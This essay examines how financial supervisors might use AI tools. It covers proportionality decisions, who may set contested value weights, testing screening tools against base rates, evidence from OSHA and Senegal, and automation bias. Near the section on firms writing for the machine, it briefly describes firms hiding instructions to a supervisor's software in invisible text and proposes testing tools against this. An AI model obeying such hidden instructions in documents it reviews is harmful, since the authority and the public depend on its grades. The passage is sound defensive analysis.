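A better model could answer only some of the questions in a proportionality decision. For example, inspectors might find that a small payments firm rarely checks where large sums come from and leaves alerts about suspicious payments unread for weeks. The firm has 40,000 customers, most of whom send money to relatives abroad. The authority can issue a warning, stop the firm from taking new customers until it improves, or withdraw its licence.

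In the EU, a restriction on the firm limits its freedom to conduct a business. The Charter of Fundamental Rights allows such limits only if they are necessary and genuinely serve the general interest. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) recounts that when the Court of Justice reviewed EU rules on storing telephone data in 2014, it considered the right at stake, the seriousness of the interference and its purpose. The supervisor must consider the same kinds of factors in three steps.

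**Suitability** concerns whether a measure would help to reduce money laundering. A model can estimate this from what similar firms did after a warning or a restriction. Supervisors tend to warn firms they expect to cooperate and restrict firms they distrust, so warnings may look more effective than they are, and the estimate has to allow for this. Past cases also provide little evidence about undetected laundering. The estimate should include how people respond to the measure, since customers of a closed firm may turn to cash couriers or to another firm with equally poor controls.

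**Necessity** concerns whether a milder measure would be enough. Software can help by searching old cases for measures that officials seldom consider, such as a limit on the size of payments or an outside monitor. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same approach to AI systems, comparing workable options, looking for less intrusive alternatives and examining who bears the consequences of errors. But a milder measure will rarely achieve quite as much as a harsher one, so a person has to decide how much money-laundering risk the authority will accept, even when software has forecast that risk.

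**Balance** requires comparing the benefits of the measure with the harm it does. Suppose a model produces these estimates for the coming year, and they are correct. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Laundered money that still gets through | People who lose access to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | €6 million | 0 |
| Limit on new customers | €3 million | 5,000 |
| Loss of licence | €1 million, through other firms | 45,000 |

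The people who lose access include 5,000 who would have joined during the year. To compare the options, the authority needs to decide how many euros of laundered money are as bad as one person losing the service. Call this number *x*. The total harm is €6 million for the warning, €3 million + 5,000*x* for the limit and €1 million + 45,000*x* for loss of the licence. The limit does less harm than the warning if *x* is below €600. Loss of the licence does less harm than the limit if *x* is below €50.

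The model has therefore made the choice much clearer. If *x* lies anywhere between €50 and €600, the authority should choose the limit, so two officials who disagree about the exact value may still agree about the measure. But the model cannot find *x* in its data. Estimating what customers would pay to keep the service partly measures how much money they have, and choosing the value that best fits the authority's past decisions would only repeat earlier choices, including the bad ones.

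A single exchange rate is also too crude, because losing the only affordable way to send money home is worse than losing one of five, and the proceeds of human trafficking are worse than those of tax evasion. The calculation leaves out the firm's owners and staff. Under proportionality, the authority may not withdraw the licence if a limit would achieve enough, even when withdrawal gives the lowest total.

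A language model could propose a value for *x* and defend it as well as most officials could, but neither would be reporting a fact. Claims about capability are therefore of little further help, and the authority has to consider who is entitled to choose the value.

A court must be able to examine the estimates behind a choice, no matter who makes it. The Dutch court that reviewed SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, looked for a fair balance between the system's purposes and its intrusion into private life. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court objected that the legislation gave no information about which facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk. A payments firm has the same difficulty if it sees only the figure of €6 million and not how the authority reached it.

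### Public interest without a target function

The payments case involves two harms, but a decision about a large bank can involve stability, competition, consumer protection and the supply of credit at once. Machado argued that supervision has "no well-defined target function to be optimised". A target function is a formula that scores every possible outcome so that software can look for the highest-scoring one.

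If a supervisor writes a formula for its goals that counts only bank failures, the best policy under that formula is to refuse every new licence and make existing banks hold so much capital that they hardly lend. The supervisor can add lending to the formula, but must then specify how much extra lending would justify one more failure. Competition and consumer protection also need weights. When two weak local banks propose to merge, the new bank may be safer but leave a town with a single lender, and whether the merger looks like a good idea depends on the weights.

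One could read Machado's argument as saying that software cannot supervise because software optimises and supervision has nothing to optimise. That argument works fairly well against older systems that learned to predict one recorded outcome, such as default, but badly against language models, which need no explicit formula from the user. Asked about the merger, a language model will discuss stability and competition and recommend an answer, much as an experienced official would.

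The argument is stronger as a claim about authority. If nobody has settled how to rank the goals, anyone who decides the case chooses a ranking. Legislators gave that choice to the supervisor, within limits, and its leaders have to defend their choices in public. When officials adopt a model's recommendation without examining how it weighed the goals, they adopt a ranking that came from the model's training and that nobody with a public mandate chose.

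Machado also promised that the ECB would not outsource public-interest judgements to "opaque black boxes". Opacity is a good reason to reject a tool, but the promise leaves open what the ECB should do with a transparent one. A clear explanation would help supervisors see that the model had given stability more weight than competition, though they would still have to decide whether they agreed.

### Whether those affected have reason to accept the decision

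A public mandate is one source of legitimacy, but philosophers disagree about what else a decision needs. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sets out the main positions. Some people judge a procedure only by its results, while others care about the procedure itself, including whether those affected can understand it and take part. Danaher combines the two views, and so would reject a procedure that was cruel to witnesses even if its results were good, or one that was respectful but led to predictably bad decisions.

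Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. A tool can contribute to this even when an official signs every decision, because it determines what the official sees. If good results make a procedure legitimate, and algorithms reach better results, it seems to follow that algorithms should have the authority. Danaher worries that people might then live under decisions whose reasoning they cannot follow or influence. He thinks rejecting such systems would sacrifice real benefits, but he doubts that people can be given enough understanding to remain proper participants.

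*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues, in reply to Danaher, that opacity takes away legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of obligations and rights, and it questions whether algorithms have such obligations in the relevant sense. This disagreement matters less to a supervisor than to a philosopher, because the authority itself owes the firm a hearing and reasons, even when it uses software. If a tool is too opaque for the authority to provide them, the decision is defective on either view.

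Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgement on grounds of equality. They argue that in a democracy, decisions should be made by people who could also be subject to them. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knowing this should affect how the juror judges, whereas software will never stand trial. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) extend the argument to mercy. They think this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle.

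They developed the idea for criminal justice, and only part of it applies to supervision. An official can never become a bank, but she might apply to become a bank director and face the same assessment she now carries out, and a food inspector might open a café. The argument is therefore strongest when a decision falls on an individual. Mercy is also more complicated in supervision than in a criminal trial, because leniency towards the payments firm may harm people who have no part in the proceedings, including victims of the crimes whose proceeds the firm moves. A sceptic could add that exchangeable roles are valuable because they encourage restraint and equal respect, and that an authority might secure both in other ways.

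Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), relies instead on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from others. Statistical models work by generalising. Suppose the payments firm's alerts went unread because its only compliance officer was in hospital. A risk score with no field for this will treat the firm like any other with a backlog. Newer software weakens part of the argument, because a language model can read the firm's explanation and take the illness into account. Whether the illness should excuse the firm still has to be decided, and past patterns cannot settle that if the case is the first of its kind.

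Survey experiments measure what people say they find fair. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI. Lat calls this the human-AI fairness gap in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*. Chen and his colleagues found that a hearing and an understandable decision could offset part of the gap. An authority could therefore gain more acceptance by improving how it listens and explains than by adding an official's name to a letter. But a popular procedure is not necessarily legitimate, since people may accept an unfair one because a person runs it. Survey respondents are also not in the position of a firm about to lose its licence.

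### The case for letting software decide

Lawyers have debated for more than a decade whether governments may automate at all, and the case in favour is stronger than many supervisors assume. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US agencies could use machine learning within existing constitutional and administrative law, even for some decisions that officials now make. Their argument relies partly on the need for people to specify what the algorithm should optimise, which means the agency controls the goal and the algorithm works like a measuring instrument. This reasoning fits a model that predicts which factories will breach pollution limits better than it fits a language model, because an official can ask a language model for a recommendation without specifying a goal.

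Human officials are also inconsistent. Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports a randomised trial in King County, Washington, in which food inspectors who visited premises in pairs disagreed about how to apply the health code about 60% of the time. A café owner has a legitimate complaint if the result depends on which inspector visits, and software that treats identical kitchens identically would resolve it. In criminal sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did.

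Closeness to the average shows little, since a model that always chose a typical sentence would come close even if the judges had good reasons to differ. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the related claim that language models make judging more objective. GPT-4.1's results in the car accident case support their caution, because the model was perfectly consistent but half of its answers were wrong. Even so, an authority that keeps a task with its officials so that firms are treated individually should check whether those officials respond to differences between firms or merely differ from one another.

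Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), examined the usual grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation and reasons, and found that none justified it in general. He suggested that people might gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human reasoning can also be opaque, as in the war crimes experiment, where the judges responded to the defendant's character but left it out of their reasons. Posner made a similar criticism of AI in an April 2026 lecture, saying that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Rejecting software on this ground would also count against human officials.

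Huq argues successfully against a general right to a human decision, but this does not show that every decision is suitable for a machine. In a close case, Posner would still want a person to "flip the coin", because people could then argue about the choice. He did not claim that the person would be more accurate. When the considerations are evenly matched, greater accuracy cannot settle the choice, but the public can still question the person who made it and eventually replace them.

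The most serious challenge to the authority claim is that elected politicians or the authority's board could set the weights in advance and let software apply them. In the payments case, the board might consult firms, customers and victims' groups and then publish a value for *x*. Everyone could see the value and object to it, and it would be the same for each firm. This could be more democratic than leaving the choice to whichever official received the file.

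Lawyers already distinguish between definitional balancing, which fixes how competing rights relate to each other in a type of situation, and balancing case by case (*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, 2025). In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe how people could instruct an AI agent before it acts, giving it rules, constraints and values, and specifying when it must hand a case to a person. Afterwards, people inspect what the agent did and revise these instructions. Baum and colleagues accept that this approach can create an illusion of control.

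Weights set in advance meet most of the authority claim, because people with a mandate have made the contested choice. They work less well when a case involves something those people did not consider. A board that chose *x* with ordinary remittance customers in mind may not have thought about a firm that serves refugees whom every bank has turned away. Boards may also refuse to publish weights for the largest decisions, since few would want to state in advance how many jobs justify a given risk to depositors. Someone then has to weigh the jobs against the risk when a case arises. A published weight is still only a policy, so the authority must remain willing to hear why it should not apply.

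### Sorting the tasks

An authority can use these arguments to sort its work by considering four properties of each task.

- **Contested values.** Would informed people who agreed on all the facts still disagree about the right outcome? If so, has anyone with a mandate settled the disagreement?
- **Unforeseen facts.** Could the answer depend on something that the authors of the rule or the builders of the tool did not provide for?
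- **Severity.** How much harm would a wrong answer do to the firm, or to others if the authority was too lenient?
- **Reversibility.** Could the authority undo the result, and would anyone notice that it needed to?

An authority should first check whether a decision involves contested values, because even perfectly accurate software cannot settle them. If the values are still contested, a person with the power to decide should choose between them. If a rule or published policy has settled them, software may complete ordinary cases, provided that unusual ones reach an official. The more severe and harder to reverse a mistake would be, the more evidence the authority then needs that the tool is reliable before using it. When a mistake would be both severe and permanent, a person should decide even under a clear rule, because the firm may have only one chance to show that the rule does not fit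 its case.

This last requirement is partly a precaution, and better tools could justify relaxing it for some decisions. Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* reports that Marlene Amstad, who chairs the Swiss financial supervisor, goes further and wants a human in the loop for all significant interventions. That is a sensible default, but an authority still has to define "significant", and the definition should cover some steps that do not look like interventions.

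| Task | Contested values | Unforeseen facts | Severity | Reversibility | Who should complete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding a bank that a return is late | None | Rare | Low | Easy | Software |
| Returning an incomplete application | None | Occasional | Usually low | Easy, if the applicant can resubmit without losing time | Software, with a way to reach an official |
| Ranking banks for inspection | Which risks deserve most attention | Common | Potentially high | Possible, but a missed bank may go unnoticed | Officials set the priorities and look for omissions; software produces the ranking |
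| Grading an inspection finding | How serious a weakness is, unless a policy defines it | Common | Moderate | Possible until the bank or authority acts on it | An official |
| Limiting new customers | Access to services against laundering risk | Common | High | Partial, because lost business may not return | An official with the power to impose it |
| Withdrawing a licence | The same conflict, with more at stake | Common | Very high | Rarely possible in practice | The body that the law empowers |

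Ranking banks for inspection is the easiest of these to mistake for a task that does not need a person, because no bank receives a formal decision and the authority can change the list at any time. But the authority may be given no reason to change it, since a bank near the bottom will not complain about the lack of attention and its depositors do not know that the list exists. Testing can show how accurately a tool ranks risks, but officials have to decide whether, for example, a small chance of a large bank failing deserves more inspectors than widespread mistreatment of customers at small ones.

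Tasks with the same name can also differ in how much judgement they need. Summarising a routine annual report is usually clerical work. Summarising the payments firm's reply to a proposed withdrawal of its licence needs judgement, because the reply might mention the compliance officer's illness in only one sentence in twenty pages, and a summary could omit it. Software can prepare the summary, but the official should also read the full reply.

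Most large decisions should therefore be split between software and an official. For the payments firm, software can collect the unread alerts, estimate the effects of each measure and search for milder ones. An official should check whether the estimates fit this firm, consider its reply and decide how much weight to give customers' access. Software can then help draft the letter from the reasons the official has recorded.

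The division can change even if the technology does not. If the board later publishes a policy on how to weigh customers' access against laundering risk, software could then recommend measures for ordinary payments firms. The case of a firm that runs the only money-transfer service to a country at war should still go to an official, because the board probably did not have such a firm in mind when it wrote the policy.

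## Testing whether a tool can be trusted with a task

A vendor's claim that its screening tool is 90% accurate is of little use to an authority until it knows which task the tool performed, on which firms, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A more testable claim would be that, on the annual returns of small payments firms, the tool flags at least 90% of those with a serious breach and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the rest. Evidence for this claim would not show that the tool works on banks, or on payments firms after the form changes. It also would not show that the tool should be allowed to close files, because a mistake there can do far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

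The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has proposed similar practices for the firms those authorities supervise. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), advises financial institutions to test AI in proportion to its importance and risk, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The advice is not binding and does not address supervisors, but a supervisor will find it awkward to ask a bank for test results if it has none for its own tools.

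### Setting up the test

The authority first has to define what counts as an error, which depends on the task. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, lends to banks against securities and checks each prospectus to see whether the security qualifies as collateral. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes the Bundesbank's work on using language models for these checks. Accepting an unsuitable security exposes the central bank to losses, whereas rejecting a suitable one inconveniences the borrowing bank, so a test should count the two kinds of error separately.

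*LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (2025) presents a search tool that takes new findings about a bank's internal risk models and retrieves similar past findings, along with the measures that followed. An irrelevant result wastes little time, but a missed finding could lead supervisors to treat two banks differently for the same weakness, and they could not tell from the search results that anything was missing.

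The authority next needs a reference set, a collection of cases for which it already knows the right answer. These cases must resemble the real work. Some of the Bundesbank's prospectuses set German and English side by side, and scanning introduces errors into the text, so a test on clean English documents would overstate the tool's accuracy. The known answers must also be reliable. Food inspectors who visited the same premises in King County often disagreed, which suggests that at least two experts should judge each case independently and that the authority should record where they differ.

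The tool must not have been built or tuned using the test's answers. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built a test of error detection from more than 900 financial documents published in 2025, after the models they tested had been trained. This protection is temporary, because a newer model may have been trained on the same documents. An authority can instead use its own confidential files, as long as it keeps them from the people who build and tune the tool.

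Serious breaches are rare, so even a large reference set may contain too few to estimate precisely what share of them the tool catches. If the set includes 20 breaches and the tool catches 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%.

The tool's score then needs to be compared with the scores of people doing the same task without it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested 12 models on Indian financial regulation, shows why. The best model answered 85% of 60 harder questions correctly, while an adult with no background in finance or law scored 80%. That difference of three questions is too small to establish that the model is better. A supervisor would want to compare the tool with its own trained staff and with the simplest rule that could do the job, such as visiting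 the firms with the most complaints.

A reference set covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, so the authority should also run the tool alongside its staff on live work. Officials decide each case without seeing the tool's output, because otherwise the results would also depend on whether they notice its mistakes. Senior colleagues then settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the tool. They also check a sample of the agreements, because the official and the tool could both be wrong. Prenio recommends involving the eventual users in testing because they are more likely to accept a tool whose output they have checked themselves.

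### Two thousand firms

An authority oversees 2,000 firms, of which 100 have a serious breach. Its tool catches 90% of the breaches and clears 90% of the sound firms.

| | Serious breach | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Cleared | 10 | 1,710 | 1,720 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Two-thirds of the flagged firms are sound, even though the tool correctly classifies 90% of sound firms and 90% of firms in breach. Only 5% of firms are in breach, so the sound firms flagged by mistake outnumber the firms flagged correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that cleared every firm would be 95% accurate without finding any breaches.

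If the authority uses the tool to choose 280 firms to inspect, it finds 90 breaches, whereas a random choice would find about 14. Inspecting a sound firm wastes an inspector's time and disrupts the firm for a few days, but the inspector looks at the evidence before anyone takes action against it. The ten firms in breach that the tool misses remain under supervision, and a complaint, an auditor's letter or next year's ranking may still lead to an inspection. The authority could never have visited all 2,000 firms, so most would have gone without a visit even if it had not used the tool. Ranking is therefore a reasonable use of this tool, provided that its list is also better than the one staff would have drawn up themselves.

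Now suppose officials used to read all 2,000 files, and the authority proposes to close the 1,720 cleared ones unseen. The tool is right about 99.4% of these, a much higher share than for the flagged firms. But the ten firms it wrongly cleared account for a tenth of all the serious breaches, and closing the files removes the step at which someone might have noticed them. The authority also loses a way to find out that the tool was wrong. If its database records those ten firms as sound, the next version of the tool will be trained on those errors.

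Officials reading every file would miss some breaches too. If the trial alongside staff shows that they miss 25 of the 100, the tool has the better record, and keeping the old method would leave more customers unprotected. But officials and the tool may miss different firms. If so, having officials briefly check the files the tool cleared would catch more breaches than either could alone.

Random checks on closed files can easily miss all ten breaches. A sample of 100 of the 1,720 files has only about a 45% chance of including even one, and the authority would need to read about 445 files to have a 95% chance. Closing files without anyone reading them can make sense when a missed breach would do little harm, as with a late form, but it is harder to justify when a firm may be spending its customers' money.

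Most screening tools give each firm a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a firm is flagged. The middle row of the table below shows the tool already described. The other rows are invented to show what might happen at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Firms flagged | Breaches caught | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 108 | 70 | 30 |
| Middle | 280 | 90 | 10 |
| Low | 572 | 97 | 3 |

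Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 172 inspections and catches 20 more breaches, or about nine inspections per additional breach. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 292 inspections and catches seven more, or about 42 per additional breach. Whether a breach is worth 42 inspections depends on the harm it does and on what else the inspectors could be doing. Officials with a mandate should choose the threshold, but the people who build a tool often choose it for them by leaving a default setting in place.

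The results also depend on how common breaches are. If the authority used the same tool on 2,000 firms of which only 20 were in breach, the tool would flag 216 firms, and 18 of those, or one in 12, would be in breach. Inspectors might then conclude that the tool had got worse, although it would be catching the same share of breaches as before.

### Keeping the result up to date

A test result applies only to the version of the tool and the kind of data tested. It may no longer hold if a vendor replaces the language model, a colleague rewords the instructions given to it, or interest rates rise and make old patterns misleading. Supervisors' data can also change simply because it is reported differently. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), reports that many authorities still collect data by email and that units often set their own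 reporting requirements without coordination. If someone moves a column in the data, the tool may suddenly flag fewer firms even though nothing about the firms has changed.

The authority can rerun the reference set whenever the model, the instructions or the reporting form changes. Between changes, it can monitor the share of firms flagged each month, broken down by type of firm. Neither check shows whether firms have changed in ways the reference set does not cover, so the authority also needs fresh cases with answers that people have established independently. It should decide before launch what result would make it switch the tool off.

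### What happened when authorities changed how they choose targets

Some of the best evidence on choosing inspections comes from US workplace safety. Between 1999 and 2014, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that listed workplaces that had had high injury rates two years earlier. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares the workplaces chosen at random with those not chosen, using lists from 2001 to 2010. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

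Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing workplaces differently for the same number of inspections. One machine-learning model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have, and another estimated how much an inspection would reduce them. They trained the models on half of the workplaces in the lottery and measured the effects on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. The benefits were similar for the lists from 2007 to 2010 when they trained the models only on earlier years, which resembles how an authority would use them.

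An economics blog post, Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), quotes the main results:

| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

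Most of the improvement came from averaging four years of injuries instead of relying on one, because a single bad year is often bad luck. OSHA could have calculated these averages in a spreadsheet. The blog post suggests using machine learning to find out how much targeting could improve, then looking for a simple rule that achieves most of that improvement. This seems right for an authority that has to explain its choices, although the gain that the rule misses could still matter when the outcome is serious injury.

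These are estimates of what OSHA could have achieved, since it never ran the alternatives. They also cover only workplaces that were already on a high-risk list, so they are weak evidence about how to choose among the millions that OSHA oversees. The benefit of an inspection is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, a 4% reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the gap between the two figures probably arises because the summary's figure does not correct for the many workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway.

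*Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors selected half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring formula selected the other half. The formula's selections uncovered 47% less evasion than the inspectors' selections and were less cost-effective. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected by the formula, which may explain part of the shortfall. A trial of this kind measures the combined effect of a tool and the willingness of staff to act on it. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have increased the evasion detected only moderately.

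The same tax administration had the opposite experience with property values. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar between officials who valued properties by judgement and an algorithm that used satellite images and details recorded by officials. Professional assessors separately valued 2,289 of the properties. Measured against the assessors' valuations, the algorithm's average error was 45% lower than that of officials using judgement. The error was 56% lower for a version that used no details from officials, because officials had entered some of the details wrongly. That version had looked weaker during development, so a laboratory test would have favoured the less accurate one.

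Knebelmann and her colleagues attribute the contrast with the audit experiment partly to data. They could calibrate the property algorithm against assessors' valuations, which were close to the true values, whereas nobody knew in advance which firms were evading tax. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled, while the officials valuing properties knew little about expensive homes. But even those officials did better than the algorithm on the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. An average score across all properties would have hidden this difference. Knebelmann and her colleagues therefore suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials if the government especially wants to avoid overcharging poorer owners.

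### Data that records only past inspections

Most authorities have worse data than OSHA had. They know what inspectors found at the firms they visited but have no comparable information about the rest. If inspectors have always concentrated on firms with foreign owners, they will have found most of their breaches there, and a model trained on those records will direct them to the same kind of firm. New findings then seem to confirm the model. Testing it on old inspections cannot reveal the problem, because those also leave out the firms that inspectors did not visit.

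Random inspections are the most direct remedy. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained their models on Pakistani income tax returns from years in which the authorities had assigned all audits at random, so the results also covered taxpayers whom no official would have picked. Few supervisors could choose every inspection at random for a whole year, but a small random share may be enough to keep a check on the model. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), an early account of the Senegalese experiment, describes desk audits of which 45% were selected by inspectors, 45% by risk score and 10% at random. Inspectors will find nothing on most random visits, but the authority will learn how common breaches are among the firms its tool would have ignored.

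### Language models and supervisory documents

There is less evidence on language models in supervision, and much of it describes the tools people have built. Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues (2025), in *Gen AI in action*, describe an event where staff from 15 institutions built tools to summarise bank reports, filter news and check documents against rules. They give no error rates for these tools. A prototype that works in a demonstration may fail on the files that supervisors find hardest.

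*How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) compared several GPT models' answers to questions about International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff reports with those of IMF economists. The models averaged 71% to 75% accuracy on ratings and matched the economists on 76% to 81% of yes-or-no questions. They did worse on open-ended questions that depended on context.

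The pattern of the errors matters more to a supervisor than those percentages, which newer models may well have improved. The models gave higher ratings than the economists, and their ratings were closer together. If a model rated banks consistently too high, a supervisor could easily correct this by lowering every score. Ratings that are too close together are harder to correct, because the weakest banks, which the ranking is meant to identify, no longer stand out from the average ones.

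A more specialised tool from the Bank for International Settlements checks prospectuses for Additional Tier 1 bonds, a form of debt meant to absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble. The wording of a prospectus can differ from the capital rules in ways that matter only when the bank is in trouble. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, use language models to find possible differences and rank them for a supervisor to review. They tested the procedure on documents from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank, and it recovered differences that later became important in disputes over who should bear the losses.

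Perez-Cruz and colleagues sensibly anonymised the documents, because a model may have read about famous disputes during training. The test shows that the procedure can find known problems. However, it covered two banks that both ended up in disputes, so it does not show how often the procedure misses a problem elsewhere, or how many harmless differences a supervisor must read to reach an important one. Those gaps are tolerable because the output is a ranked list for a person to work through, but they would be serious if an authority treated an empty list as approval.

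In the Indian test, both the models and the human reader did worst on questions that required several steps of calculation from a regulatory text. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* suggests that the difficulty lies in the task itself rather than the prompts. A supervisor could have the language model find the relevant figures and leave the calculation to ordinary software, which is easier to test.

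### Faults that a good score can hide

A language model can produce content that is not in the file. Machado called confident but wrong answers "outright dangerous" in supervision, though he gave no figures for how often the ECB's tools produce them. An invented fine in a candidate's record is much worse than an overlooked page number, so the authority should count invented facts separately from other mistakes. It can also test the tool with questions that the file does not answer, to check whether the tool replies that the information is missing.

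Citations are the usual safeguard. Machado wants the evidence to be "one click away", and Prenio describes an authority whose planned chatbot will give references for its answers about regulation. His claim that this eliminates the "black-box" problem found in other chatbots is too optimistic. A real reference can still fail to support the sentence attached to it, perhaps because the rule applies to insurers or a later amendment replaced it. A convincing reference may even make an unsupported claim look checked. Experts can test for this by taking a sample of answers, splitting each into separate claims and comparing every claim with the passage cited. This gives the share of claims that the sources support, which can be much lower than the share of answers that contain a source.

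An explanation can also misdescribe how the tool reached its answer, as Posner warned of AI judges. A language model might attribute a bank's low score to poor governance when something else in the file produced it. Changing the file might expose this error, though reading the explanation more carefully will not. The tester replaces the governance section with one describing good governance and runs the tool again. If the score stays the same, governance did not drive it in the way the explanation described. The tester can also change details that should not affect the score, such as the bank's name or the order of the documents.

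Researchers use the same method on people. In the Dakar study, officials valued properties from photographs, and they valued the same property 31% lower when they read that the owner had retired. Retired owners did not have cheaper properties. An authority that tests its software this way could learn a good deal by testing some of its staff the same way.

### Firms that write for the machine

Once a firm knows that software will read its submission, it has a reason to write for the software. Johnson and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the workplace safety study, where crossing the injury threshold raised a workplace's chance of inspection by about 31 percentage points. Employers just above the threshold therefore had good reason to report fewer injuries, but the researchers found no unusual cluster of workplaces just below it.

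Employers had little chance to exploit it, however. The threshold usually changed from year to year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier, so they could hardly have known which number to aim for. OSHA also audited a random sample of reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. A bank submitting a recovery plan has a much better chance, because it can ask a commercial language model what a supervisor would criticise in its draft and revise the text until the model finds nothing more. Some of these revisions will improve the plan itself, but others will improve only its wording. A dishonest firm could also hide instructions to the supervisor's software in text invisible to human readers.

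Machado described three countermeasures to the danger of AI reviewing what AI has written. Supervisors sample raw data, which might mean opening individual loan files to check a report that lending standards are sound. They compare a bank's account with independent indicators, such as what investors charge to lend to it. They also question "anything that looks too neat". The first two are stronger because they rely on information that better writing cannot change. Questioning neat documents may not work for long, since a bank can ask its software for a less polished draft.

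The choice of inputs can offer similar protection. The more accurate of the two algorithms in Dakar used only a property's location and built area, which an owner cannot easily disguise. Bank supervisors have fewer such facts, but they can give more weight to transaction records than to narrative, and random inspections select firms regardless of how well they write.

An authority can also test whether writing style or hidden instructions affect a tool's grades before firms discover that they do. Staff take a weak recovery plan that they have already assessed, rewrite it in confident and orderly prose without changing the facts, and submit both versions to the tool. They can repeat the test with hidden instructions added to the plan. If the polished version earns a better grade, the tool is partly grading the writing, and the authority should not use its grades to decide which banks to leave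 alone.

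## Knowing how people behave when they review a machine's output

A tool that has passed its tests will still make mistakes, and most authorities count on an official to catch them. The official may accept a wrong output even though the file contains evidence against it, which is called automation bias, or she may override a correct one. She may also follow the tool selectively, accepting outputs that confirm a prejudice and questioning those that do not.

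An authority needs to know which of these failures it has, because fixing one can make another worse. Telling staff to be more sceptical should make them accept fewer wrong outputs, but they will probably reject more correct ones too. An authority can't learn much from the acceptance rate alone. An official who accepts 95% of a tool's outputs may be carefully checking a tool that is right 95% of the time, or she may be approving almost everything without checking it.

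### Accepting wrong outputs

One direct measurement comes from an experiment, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This does not mean that they accepted 45.5% of the AI's mistakes, or that they would have made fewer errors without the AI.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research, much of it on aviation, and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The systems they covered were far simpler than a language model, but their conclusion is still a reason to doubt that an authority can solve the problem with a warning and a training course.

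Mistakes are also harder to catch when they are rare. In the earlier example of 2,000 firms, an official who read all 1,720 cleared files would come across one missed breach in every 172 files. She would need unusual discipline to read every file equally closely.

It is less clear that people trust machines more than they trust each other. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction about teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow it than the second, and further experiments with 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants gave the same result.

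Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no automation bias, but they were testing whether people defer more to machines than to other people. An authority also has to worry about ordinary deference, because a wrong risk score does the same harm if staff would have believed a colleague just as readily.

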